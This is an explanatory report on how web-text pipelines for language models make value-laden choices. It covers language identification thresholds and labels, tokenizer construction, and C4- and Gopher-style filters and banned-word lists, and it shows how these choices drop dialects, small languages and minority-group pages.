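# Value choices in the tokenizers, quality filters and preprocessing defaults of language models

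## How web pages become training text

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from very large amounts of it, most of which comes from the public web. Raw web pages make poor training material because they contain menus, cookie notices, error messages and spam alongside the writing, and the same text often appears at many addresses. Developers therefore put the pages through a pipeline, a series of steps that turns them into training text. Many of the settings in these steps are defaults, which a project adopts from a tool or an earlier project without a new reason for choosing them.

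The pipeline removes far more than it keeps. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open English-language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, gives counts for its web text:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters and a check for English | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
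| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the model. Some 26 billion of the missing documents were exact copies of others, so much of the loss is easy to defend. The rest were removed based on someone's judgment of what counts as English and as good text.

### The steps in order

Most open pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. Some selection has already happened by this point. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites research on crawlers in general suggesting that their rules for choosing pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language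 institutional sites.

Next, a parser extracts the text by stripping out the page's code and trying to separate the main text from menus, footers and advertisements. *FLUX* (2026) treats the choice of parser as a trade-off between how much text survives, how clean it is and how much computing the parser needs. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, failed extraction and a minimum length of 300 characters together removed 58% of 1.88 billion saved pages.

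Language identification (langID) then labels each text with a language and a confidence score, so developers can keep the languages they want. Because it has to run over billions of pages, most projects choose a fast classifier that uses short sequences of letters.

Rule-based filters discard pages based on simple counts, such as too few words or too many repeated lines. They catch boilerplate and machine output, which are common on the web. Albalak and colleagues recount that the creators of the Pile, an early open corpus, searched it for the most common 13-unit sequences and found repeated characters, such as a string of dashes that occurred 11 million times.

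In quality scoring, a model scores each page, and developers drop the low-scoring pages or use the high-scoring ones more often. The score may measure how closely a page resembles a reference corpus, which is text the developers chose as an example of good writing, often Wikipedia. It may also predict a rating for a trait such as educational value.

Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical texts, which saves computing time and makes a model less likely to memorise passages. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

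Finally, developers need a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a piece of a word. Models process and generate text as tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Developers build the vocabulary from a sample of text or reuse an existing one.

Projects vary this order. The Olmo 3 team ran language identification after most of its rules and scored quality after deduplication. The order matters to an auditor because a filter's removal rate (the share of a group's pages it discards) depends on which pages earlier steps let through.

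Nobody seriously proposes skipping selection. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) trained small models in nine languages on text from successive stages of their pipeline. Scores generally rose with each stage, though deduplication did little for some languages. They also note that their test tasks do not measure bias or diversity. The experiments therefore support filtering, but they do not show whether a different filter would have worked as well and kept more people's writing.

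### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to build the vocabulary, began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words. The paper's sample code uses a tiny text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The algorithm starts with single letters and an end-of-word marker. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.

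| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end marker | 9 | est, at the end of a word |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |

The code merges "es" first because the pair occurs nine times, in all six copies of "newest" and all three of "widest". Two other pairs also occur nine times, and the code breaks the tie by taking the first one it encountered. The fifth merge joins "lo" and "w". After ten merges, where the sample code stops, "newest" and "low" are single tokens, but "lower" is still split into four: "low", "e", "r" and the end marker.

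This result comes from how often "lower" appears in the text, not from the word itself. If the text had contained it twenty times instead of twice, the same procedure would have made it a single token after five merges, and "newest" would still have been in six pieces. The size of the vocabulary equals the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, and developers fix the number of merges in advance. The vocabulary therefore has room for a limited number of strings, and their frequency in the tokenizer's training text determines which ones are included. A language that makes up little of that text gets few entries, so its speakers need more tokens than English speakers do for the same content. The ratio between the two token counts is known as the token premium.

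### Where the evidence comes from

Leading laboratories publish little about any of these steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures about their flagship models as of May 2025. Eight disclosed none of five basic properties of their training data, including its size and mix of languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of 34 points for openness about the data, computing and other resources behind their models. IBM earned all 34, which suggests that companies withhold this information by choice. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers cleaning and filtering, but Orr finds the early disclosures vague, with very little on why companies processed their data as they did.

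Most of what researchers know comes instead from open corpora, whose makers publish the text or the code that produces it. Six of them recur in the research:

- C4 is about 750 gigabytes of English text that Google engineers filtered from a single month of Common Crawl.
- FineWeb is a much larger English corpus from the company Hugging Face, drawn from nearly a hundred crawls.
- FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.
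- FineWeb2 extends the FineWeb approach to other languages, with five billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script.
- DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a testbed for comparing filters, together with an English corpus that a quality classifier selected.
- RedPajama-v2, from the company Together AI, covers five European languages and supplies quality measurements with each page, so that users can set their own cut-offs.

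Findings from these corpora apply to a closed commercial model only by inference, since its developer may still use the same tools or may have replaced them years ago.

### When a setting is a value decision

Many settings are purely technical. For example, a program finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each text, and any sound fingerprinting method would find the same copies. A setting becomes a value decision when a workable alternative exists and the choice changes whose language the corpus includes or how much speakers of a language pay to use the model.

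Developers disagree about how high a page's confidence score must be for it to count as English. Google's team set the threshold at 0.99 for C4, Hugging Face at 0.65 for FineWeb, and the Allen Institute at 0.5 for its earlier corpus, Dolma. All three trained models on the resulting text. Albalak and colleagues point out that a lower threshold can offset some of the bias that language identifiers show against minority dialects such as African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. They also report that the C4 team justified 0.99 on the grounds that plenty of text remained, which doesn't address whose pages were removed.

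Value decisions are hardest to contest when nobody gave a reason for them, as is usually the case with defaults. For *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about the list of more than 400 "bad words" that the team used to throw out pages. None of the nine engineers was in charge of the data. They were reluctant to impose their own beliefs about good web content, and Google would not have let them release a list of their own. So they used a public list that engineers at the image company Shutterstock had written to clean up search suggestions, in effect adopting the opinions of people who had been working on a different problem.

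Later projects reuse choices like this. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model, notes that C4-style rules reappear in FineWeb and RedPajama-v2. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, describes a pipeline with a widely used language identifier, rules modelled on those of C4 and DeepMind's model Gopher, and FineWeb's near-duplicate settings, though its developers added their own checks for Turkish. Olmo 3 uses a tokenizer derived from one of OpenAI's.

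Reusing existing rules makes results easier to compare, which is why the CuraWeb team followed the DCLM and FineWeb procedures. It also avoids the work of testing each rule, which can mean training one model with the rule and another without it. But long use is weak evidence that a setting is right. Albalak and colleagues observed in 2024 that the standard rules had barely changed in several years. They knew of no systematic comparison, and could not tell whether the rules were optimal or few people had looked for better ones. Penedo and colleagues have since shown that at least one alternative works. They adjusted the thresholds to the statistics of each language, and their corpus produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora did in 11 of 14 languages. That result is for the whole pipeline, so the thresholds can account for only part of the improvement.

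### Languages, dialects and standard varieties

Sociolinguists call the beliefs behind such settings a language ideology. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as common but often unspoken beliefs about language that justify its social use and structure. One example is the belief that edited news prose is simply better English than a teenager's blog. Gururangan and colleagues measured a similar preference in a replica of the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3. They consider a corpus free of ideology impossible, so they ask developers to choose an ideology that suits the purpose of the corpus and to state their choice.

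Many of these beliefs concern the standard variety of a language, the form that schools, publishers and governments have set down in dictionaries and grammars and treat as correct. Its prestige comes from those institutions, since other dialects follow rules just as consistently. A dialect is the form of a language used in a region or social group, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. In AAL, for example, "she be working" means she works regularly, and "she working" means she is working now, a distinction that standard English verbs do not mark in the same way.

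The distinction between a dialect and a separate language is partly political. The accepted list of languages does not match which speakers can understand each other. Norwegian and Swedish speakers largely can, as can Hindi and Urdu speakers in everyday conversation, yet all four count as separate languages. Mandarin and Cantonese are not mutually intelligible in speech, but official usage in China treats both as dialects of Chinese. These classifications depend on borders, scripts, religion and schooling at least as much as on grammar.

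Anyone who builds a language identifier has to settle this disputed line by choosing a fixed list of labels. The identifier used for FineWeb has 176 labels, and the one used for FineWeb2 has 1,880. Penedo and colleagues explain that a page in a language without a label is either dropped from the corpus or labeled as another language.

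## Identifying the language of a page

The fixed list of labels comes from how these programs work. Most large open corpora rely on fastText, an open-source text classifier that *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard. FineWeb's identifier, lid.176, and FineWeb2's, GlotLID, are both fastText models.

### How an identifier chooses a label

GlotLID works with words and with character n-grams, which are short runs of neighbouring characters. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, set the length of these runs at two to five characters, so the word "wetin" (Nigerian Pidgin for "what") contributes "we", "eti", "etin" and several others. During training, the program learns a list of 256 numbers for each run. It then labels a new text in four steps:

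1. It averages the number lists for everything in the text.
2. From that average, it computes a score for each label. The scores add up to 1.
3. It selects the label with the highest score.
4. If that score falls below the user's threshold, it returns "undetermined" instead.

The method doesn't use grammar or meaning, so a few frequent strings can make it misidentify a language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes an n-gram identifier used at Google to collect web text in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia. Half of the collected text was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess" and "essa" are among the most common strings in Oromo.

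The top score, which developers often call the identifier's confidence, measures only how well one label fits relative to the others on the identifier's list, so even a page in an unlisted language can get a high score. If a page's language has a close relative on the list, the identifier may split the score between the two, and a threshold that suits other languages then removes the page.

### Which labels to include

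A missing language label harms both the people who write that language and those whose language it is mistaken for. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked the 654 websites behind the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus, and found that 16% of the text was Kazakh or Arabic. The share was 33% in OSCAR, a similar corpus. Kazakhs in China write their language in an Arabic script that resembles the Uyghur one. CulturaX had 18 gigabytes of Kazakh in Cyrillic script but no category for Kazakh in Arabic script, so these writers' text was missing from the Kazakh data and contaminated the Uyghur data.

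The language identifier used for HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus, had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin letters, which Serbs also use widely. According to Fedorova and colleagues, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. The identifier also had no label for computer code or garbled characters, and much of this text was labelled Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. The new version of the identifier adds labels for Latin-script Serbian and for "not a language".

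Longer lists reduce such errors, but the program must then distinguish more languages, often with little training text for each. Penedo and colleagues trained models on the pages that lid.176 and GlotLID selected in nine languages. GlotLID's pages produced better models in the larger languages and slightly worse models in the smaller ones. The researchers still chose GlotLID because it covers many more languages.

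An identifier can also fail to recognise a language it has a label for. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) tested three identifiers on 40 texts in Somali, which has about 25 million speakers. GlotLID recognised 29 of the texts and lid.176 recognised three. The test was very small and had a single annotator, but a result that low is unlikely to be due to chance. Both CulturaX and CC-100, another multilingual corpus, used lid.176.

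Close varieties are harder still because speakers themselves disagree about them. When Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked volunteers to label web text, 2,043 lines received two different labels, and in 1,218 of these both labels were kinds of Arabic. Builders have three options:

- **Merge the varieties.** Fedorova and colleagues put eight Arabic dialects under one label because the identifier kept mixing them up. The label becomes more reliable, but nobody can tell from it how much Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic the corpus contains, or notice if a later filter removes it all.
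- **Split them.** Each dialect stays visible, but many pages will have the wrong label.
- **Keep both levels.** GlotLID has a label for Akan, a language of Ghana, and another for its variety Twi. Users can add the scores of the varieties together when they only need the broader language.

The third option is usually the safest, because a builder can merge labels later but has to rerun the identifier to split a merged one.

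### Where to set the threshold

For English, even C4's threshold of 0.99 left plenty of text. The choice of threshold matters more in smaller languages, and many projects use the same one for every language. CC-100 uses 0.5, and mC4, a multilingual corpus from Google, uses 0.7. Penedo and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.7 discards 3% of the pages that GlotLID labels as Arabic, but at least 70% of those it labels as Swahili.

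They therefore set a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below its median score but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. To check the formula, they trained small models on text selected at various thresholds. The formula's threshold was in the best-performing range for seven of nine languages. For Hindi it was too strict, at 0.68, when the best range was roughly 0.48 to 0.56. For Swahili, even the minimum threshold of 0.3 removed 64% of the pages, and a model trained on the remaining pages scored higher than one trained on all of them. Many of the discarded pages were probably noise or another language, but test scores don't measure how many were good Swahili.

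### Whole pages or single lines

FineWeb2 and HPLT give each page one language label. This takes little compute, and longer texts are easier to identify, but a Welsh article with a long English comment thread may count as English and disappear from the Welsh corpus.

Labelling smaller units can separate the two. Caswell and colleagues labelled every sentence, took the most common label as the language of the page, and kept only the sentences that matched it. They acknowledge that this may lose text from multilingual pages. Kargaran and colleagues recommend filtering line by line for small languages, where purity matters most. But a short line contains few n-grams, so errors become more frequent.

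Neither method works well on sentences that mix languages, which many bilingual speakers write, because the identifier returns a single label. The CommonLID project had the same difficulty with human annotators and told them to pick the language that seemed dominant.

### Why small languages fill up with wrong pages

Three measures describe an identifier's errors for a given language:

- **Precision** is the share of pages with the label that really are in the language.
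- **Recall** is the share of the language's pages that get the label.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of all other pages that wrongly get it.

Suppose a crawl has one billion pages, of which 10,000 are in a small language. An identifier with 95% recall finds 9,500 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.01%, it also wrongly labels about 100,000 other pages as being in that language, so fewer than 9% of the pages in the corpus are in the right language. On a test set split evenly between the language and everything else, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.99%.

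Caswell and colleagues give the general formula precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f), where x is the language's share of the crawl, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The table applies it to a billion pages with 95% recall.

| Pages in the language | False positive rate | Right pages found | Wrong pages added | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 100,000 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 9,500 | 10,000 | 49% |
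| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 9,500 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 95 million | 90,000 | 99.9% |

An error rate that has little effect on a large language's corpus can ruin a small one's. The rate in the example is realistic, since Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages. Languages with a widespread close relative do worse than average. Nigerian Pidgin, for instance, shares much of its vocabulary with English, so even a small proportion of mislabelled English pages can outnumber the real Nigerian Pidgin pages in its corpus.

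### What people found when they read the results

Language identifiers that do very well on ordinary tests can perform badly on web text, as Google found in 2020 when it tried to build a corpus in 1,000 languages. Caswell and colleagues trained an identifier for 1,629 languages that had a median F1 of 97.9 on ordinary tests, where F1 combines precision and recall and 100 is perfect. They then ran a 224-language version on about 100 billion web documents. Speakers of each language checked, or of a closely related one, judged samples of the output, and the median precision was 5.5%. The text labelled Aymara, an Andean language, was mostly garbled characters from old fonts.

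Median precision rose to about 50% with word-list filtering and to 71.2% with a larger neural network that also learned from the noisy crawl, but neither approach was better for every language. Word lists raised precision for Oromo from 5% to 80%, while the network reached only 33%. For Bhojpuri, a close relative of Hindi, word lists brought no improvement and the network raised precision from 4% to 83%. Precision for Swiss German never rose above 16%.

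CommonLID tests newer identifiers on web text. More than eighty volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, marked the language of lines in pages from Common Crawl and an existing multilingual corpus. The resulting test set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have more than 100 lines. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight identifiers on it and on five older test sets, including FLORES+, which consists of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia sites. The table gives each identifier's average F1 on the languages it covers.

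| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID varieties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

Every identifier scored lower on web text, and GlotLID fell by 28 points. CLD2, an older program trained on web pages, scored highest, although it covers far fewer language varieties. If languages that an identifier doesn't cover are scored as zero, GlotLID leads by 60.4 to 49.5. GlotLID's mistakes include labelling an English list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a French advertisement for an investment adviser as Dutch.

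OpenAI's GPT-5, a large language model, scored lower than GlotLID on a pooled sample of 15,000 texts from all the test sets. It scored 91.8 to GlotLID's 93.5 in 76 widely supported languages, and 70.3 to 90.0 across 1,351 languages. The second comparison favors GlotLID, because many of those texts are Bible passages and GlotLID learned most small languages from the Bible. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may have narrowed the gap. But GPT-5 needed vastly more computing power than GlotLID, which matters because a pipeline has to label billions of pages.

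CommonLID probably still overstates how well identifiers work. Annotators cannot search the whole web for a rare language, so the team used existing identifiers to choose which pages to show them. The annotators therefore never saw writing that no identifier recognises, and some volunteers had very little to label. The final test set has only two lines of Nigerian Pidgin.

The reliance on scripture also affects the corpora. In 70% of FineWeb2's combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Penedo and colleagues attribute this partly to how little else is online in these languages and partly to the narrow range of the identifier's training texts. An identifier trained only on scripture in a language may well fail to recognize that language in a chat forum.

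### Cleaning a corpus without losing dialects

FineWeb2 tried to remove pages labeled with the wrong language by using word lists. For each language, it collected distinctive words, defined as those with at least 85% of their occurrences in that language across a large multilingual collection. It then measured the share of 10,000 documents per language that contained none of these words, which it calls the contamination score. The score was above 10% for about a third of some 1,900 languages, and in those languages FineWeb2 removed every document without a distinctive word.

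This rule was too strict for Nigerian Pidgin, which has few words that English lacks. So the team restored documents whose web address contained a hint such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". That recovered Pidgin documents such as football reports, but ".ng" also matches any English page on a Nigerian site if GlotLID had mislabelled the page as Pidgin.

Native speakers checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

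| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The word lists worked well for Bavarian. Gilaki improved a great deal, but nearly three-quarters of its documents were still in another language. Moroccan Arabic lost a ninth of its genuine documents, and almost all of those that remained were still mislabelled. The last column also leaves out any genuine page that GlotLID had labelled as another language, such as a Gilaki page labelled as Persian, because the word lists can only remove pages.

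Stricter methods produce cleaner corpora but lose more text in the varieties closest to a large language. One such method keeps a text only when two identifiers agree. Fedorova and colleagues found that combining OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID gave the lowest false positive rate on three general test sets, and HPLT 4.0 uses this method. But when they tried it on posts by about 120 Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed, so the method would have discarded every user's posts.

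Word lists involve a similar bias. A rule that keeps only pages with words like "wetin" drops pages by writers whose Pidgin is closer to English. How much loss is acceptable depends on the use. A researcher studying Pidgin grammar may need a pure sample, while a developer who wants a model to understand Pidgin speakers has more reason to tolerate some stray English. Penedo and colleagues also released their corpus as it was before filtering, so others can choose differently.

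### English that identifiers do not recognise

Language identifiers can misclassify writing in a dialect of a widely spoken language as being in some other language. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that the more a tweet's wording resembled African American Language, the more often identifiers labelled it as non-English. Most of the tweets they checked that had been labelled non-English were in English.

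Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, extended the test to 20,000 tweets and four identifiers. A statistical model based on census data classed the wording of half the tweets as typical of Black neighbourhoods and the other half as typical of white ones. In tweets of up to five words, Twitter's identifier recognised 54.0% of the first group as English and 73.7% of the second. The gaps for the other three identifiers ranged from 2.8 to 15.1 percentage points. In tweets of more than 15 words, no gap exceeded four points, and Twitter's identifier recognised a larger share of the first group than of the second.

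These identifiers are now old, and most web pages are longer than a tweet, so the effect is probably smaller for a filter that labels whole pages. It could be larger again where a pipeline labels single lines or short comments. The tests also counted only the top label. A filter with a threshold of 0.99 would also remove pages that the identifier labeled as English with a score of, say, 0.95.

Lowering the threshold cannot recover all misidentified text. One popular identifier labelled the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

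*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open, mainly English corpora and found that African American Language (AAL) made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automated language, toxicity and quality filters it studied were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAL, so AAL can be filtered out at steps other than language identification.

### How to check an identifier

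Before processing a crawl, a builder should run the identifier on text from every group the model is meant to serve, including speakers of English dialects. Web or social media text is best, because Wikipedia articles and Bible passages may be in the identifier's training data. For each group, the builder should record how many texts get the right label and pass the threshold, with separate figures for short and long texts.

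Checking the size of each language's corpus after language identification is an easy way to spot possible errors. GlotLID initially assigned two terabytes of text to Dagbani, a Ghanaian language with about a million speakers, and nearly all of it was English or German. An unexpectedly small corpus is also suspicious. Fedorova and colleagues noticed that HPLT had very little Bengali and Tamil for the number of people who speak them.

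Speakers should then read a random sample of pages under each label. A hundred pages are enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. They should also read a sample of the pages that fell below the threshold. For a small language or dialect, they should read another sample from the pages labeled as its largest relative, such as English for Nigerian Pidgin. If they find their own language in either of these additional samples, the builder needs a lower threshold, a new label or a better identifier.

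## Removing pages by rules and word lists

Once a page has a language label, the pipeline applies its rule-based filters. Most of the rules come from two English-language projects, Google's C4 (2019) and DeepMind's Gopher (2021). Each rule assumes something about what normal English prose looks like, so it can reject good writing in other languages and good English that isn't prose.

### C4's rules for lines and pages

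C4 keeps a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. According to Albalak and colleagues, it then discards pages that have fewer than three sentences or contain a curly bracket (a sign of programming code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the minimums as three words per line and five sentences per page, so anyone who reuses the rules should check the code.

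The punctuation rule suits English, but Hindi sentences end in "।", Chinese ones in "。" and Amharic ones in "።", while Thai usually puts only a space between sentences. Applied literally, the rule would delete almost every line in these languages. For the multilingual mC4, Google's team instead required each page to have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. This rule is biased against Chinese pages, since 200 characters hold about 35 words in English but more than 100 in Chinese.

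The rule also removes English that isn't in full sentences. It keeps only one of the first four lines of William Blake's "The Tyger" ("Could frame thy fearful symmetry?"). It would also delete a chat message such as "ok see you at eight then" and a product detail such as "100% cotton, machine wash cold".

Two teams tested the punctuation rule on English and made opposite decisions. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained small models on text with and without C4's rules. The punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but it removed about 30% of the text. Together, the other C4 rules they tested gave a better result and removed about 7%, so FineWeb kept them and dropped the punctuation rule. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the punctuation rule worked better alone than C4's full set, and best combined with Gopher's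 rules, so Dolma kept it and dropped C4's other rules.

FineWeb replaced the punctuation rule with a milder one that removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. To find such thresholds, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. They kept three of 16 candidate rules, which together removed 22% of the text and raised test scores by about 1%. Blake's four lines pass the new punctuation rule but fail another of the three, which removes pages where at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters.

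### Gopher's rules for words, symbols and repetition

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) chose simple rules to filter Gopher's training text because they feared that a filter trained on examples such as Wikipedia could remove some dialects from it. In their tests, models trained on the filtered text did much better than those trained on unfiltered text. But nearly all of that text was English, and some of the rules are specific to English.

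| What a page must have | Good writing the rule can reject |
|---|---|
| 50 to 100,000 words | Short posts, and text without spaces if the program counts words by spaces |
| An average word length of 3 to 10 characters | Languages with very short or very long words |
| No more than one hash sign, and one ellipsis, per ten words | Posts with many hashtags, and chat that uses "..." between thoughts |
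| No more than 90% of lines starting with a bullet point | Product specifications and ingredient lists |
| At least one letter in 80% of its words | Price lists and sports results |
| At least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | Every language other than English, and some English lists |
| Limited repetition, such as no more than 30% duplicate lines | Songs, prayers and poems with refrains |

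Chinese text can fail the word-length rule in two ways. The sentence "今天天气很好，我们去公园散步。" means "The weather is nice today, let's go for a walk in the park." A program that splits text at spaces treats it as one word of 15 characters, which is above the upper limit. A program that uses Chinese word segmentation splits it into eight words averaging 1.6 characters, which is below the lower limit.

At the other extreme, Greenlandic builds long words from many parts. In Greenlandic, the first sentence of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has seven words averaging about 16 letters, while the words in the English version average about four letters. German compounds such as "Krankenversicherungskarte" (health insurance card) are long too, but they rarely push a page's average over the limit. Some developers adjust the range by hand. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), which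 describes a multilingual model, gives a range of 3 to 13 characters for German and 2 to 13 for Czech, which has many one-letter words.

The repetition rules are meant to remove spam and menus, but they also penalise poems and songs. A song with four four-line verses, each followed by the same four-line chorus, has 32 lines. Twelve of these (37.5%) repeat earlier lines, so a page with only the lyrics fails.

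English prose easily passes the required-word rule, since almost any 50-word paragraph contains two of the required English words. When *AboutMe* (2024) applied Gopher's rules to web pages on which people and organisations describe themselves, the length and repetition rules flagged the most pages.

### What C4's banned words removed

C4's engineers used a borrowed word list to keep out offensive language, including hateful, obscene and sexual text. They removed every page that contained even one listed word.

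In 2021, Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the text, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average remaining page. Such a rule would be expected to remove longer pages, because a long court ruling or medical article has more chances to contain a listed word.

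The researchers then estimated each page's dialect with the census-based model from the earlier studies of tweets.

| Variety the page most resembled | Pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American Language | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The 42% may overstate the loss for AAL in general. The model learned from tweets rather than web pages, and the list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. That word could lead the model to classify a page as AAL and also cause the list to remove it. The list was also not the main reason that C4 has so little AAL. The model classified only 0.07% of the remaining pages as AAL, and the removal rates imply that the share was only about 0.11% before the list was applied.

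Pages about some minority groups were also more likely to be removed. Of 22 sets of identity terms, those for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

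The same sample also supports using the list, since most of its pages were the kind of text the engineers wanted to exclude. A program sorted a larger sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 topics, of which 16 were largely sexual and accounted for 31% of the pages. Some of the other topics contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The list therefore removed a lot of the text it targeted, along with a great deal of ordinary writing. The audit didn't measure how much offensive text stayed in C4. Dodge and colleagues note that hateful writing often contains no listed word, and they recommend against such lists.

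The list also affected the tokenizer for Google's T5 model. Google built the tokenizer from the filtered text, so it has no entry for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Rae and colleagues used Google's SafeSearch filter instead of a word list, citing the evidence against such lists. A toxicity classifier flagged 0.6% of documents in Gopher's training data, compared with 4.3% in the data for OpenAI's GPT-2, although the two collections also drew on different sources. FineWeb blocks known adult sites by web address. This method doesn't depend on how people write, so it is less likely to penalise a dialect, but it misses offensive pages on ordinary sites.

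### Setting thresholds for each language

Developers who filter many languages cannot tune every rule by hand. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues compared five automatic ways to set a threshold, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. Suppose the English limit on a page's average word length is 10 characters, which removes 1% of English pages. The typical English page averages 5 characters per word, with a standard deviation of 2. In another language, the typical page averages 8, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

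| Method | How it sets the limit | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| English | Keeps the English limit | 10 |
| MeanStd | Stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean | 14.25 |
| MedianRatio | Scales the limit by the ratio of the two medians | 16 |
| Quantile | Removes the same share of pages as in English | The length that 1% of pages exceed |
| 10Tail | Removes the most extreme 10% | The length that 10% of pages exceed |

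The four adaptive methods need a sample of text in each language, and the team tried both Wikipedia and Common Crawl pages. They tested the methods on Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For three groups of rules, they trained a separate model on the output of each method in each language, 207 models in all. They then ranked the methods by the models' test scores. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better.

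| Group of rules | No filter | English limits | Best method | Text the best method removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's own rules | 7.00 | Not tested | 3.00 (10Tail, Wikipedia) | 40% |
| Gopher's word and symbol rules | 6.33 | Not tested | 3.22 (Quantile, Wikipedia) | 47% |
| Gopher's repetition rules | 6.22 | 4.22 | 2.22 (MeanStd, Common Crawl) | 26% |

The team ruled out any combination in which a single rule would remove either more than 75% of the text in some language or none of it. That excluded the unchanged English limits for two of the three groups. For repetition, the English limits beat no filtering, which suggests that spam is repetitive in similar ways across languages. Adapted limits ranked higher than both.

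Filtering with the chosen methods improved the models in all nine languages, but ranks don't show how large the differences between methods were. In some languages, a corpus that specialists built for that language alone still produced a better model than FineWeb2 did.

### What remains a choice

Automatic thresholds still depend on the text used to calculate them. With the Quantile method, FineWeb's rules removed 34% of the text when the team calculated thresholds from Common Crawl and 44% when they used Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles have long, punctuated lines, so thresholds based on them are likely to remove more text from forums and chat. For languages without a Wikipedia, FineWeb2 uses GlotLID's training texts, which for many small languages are mostly scripture.

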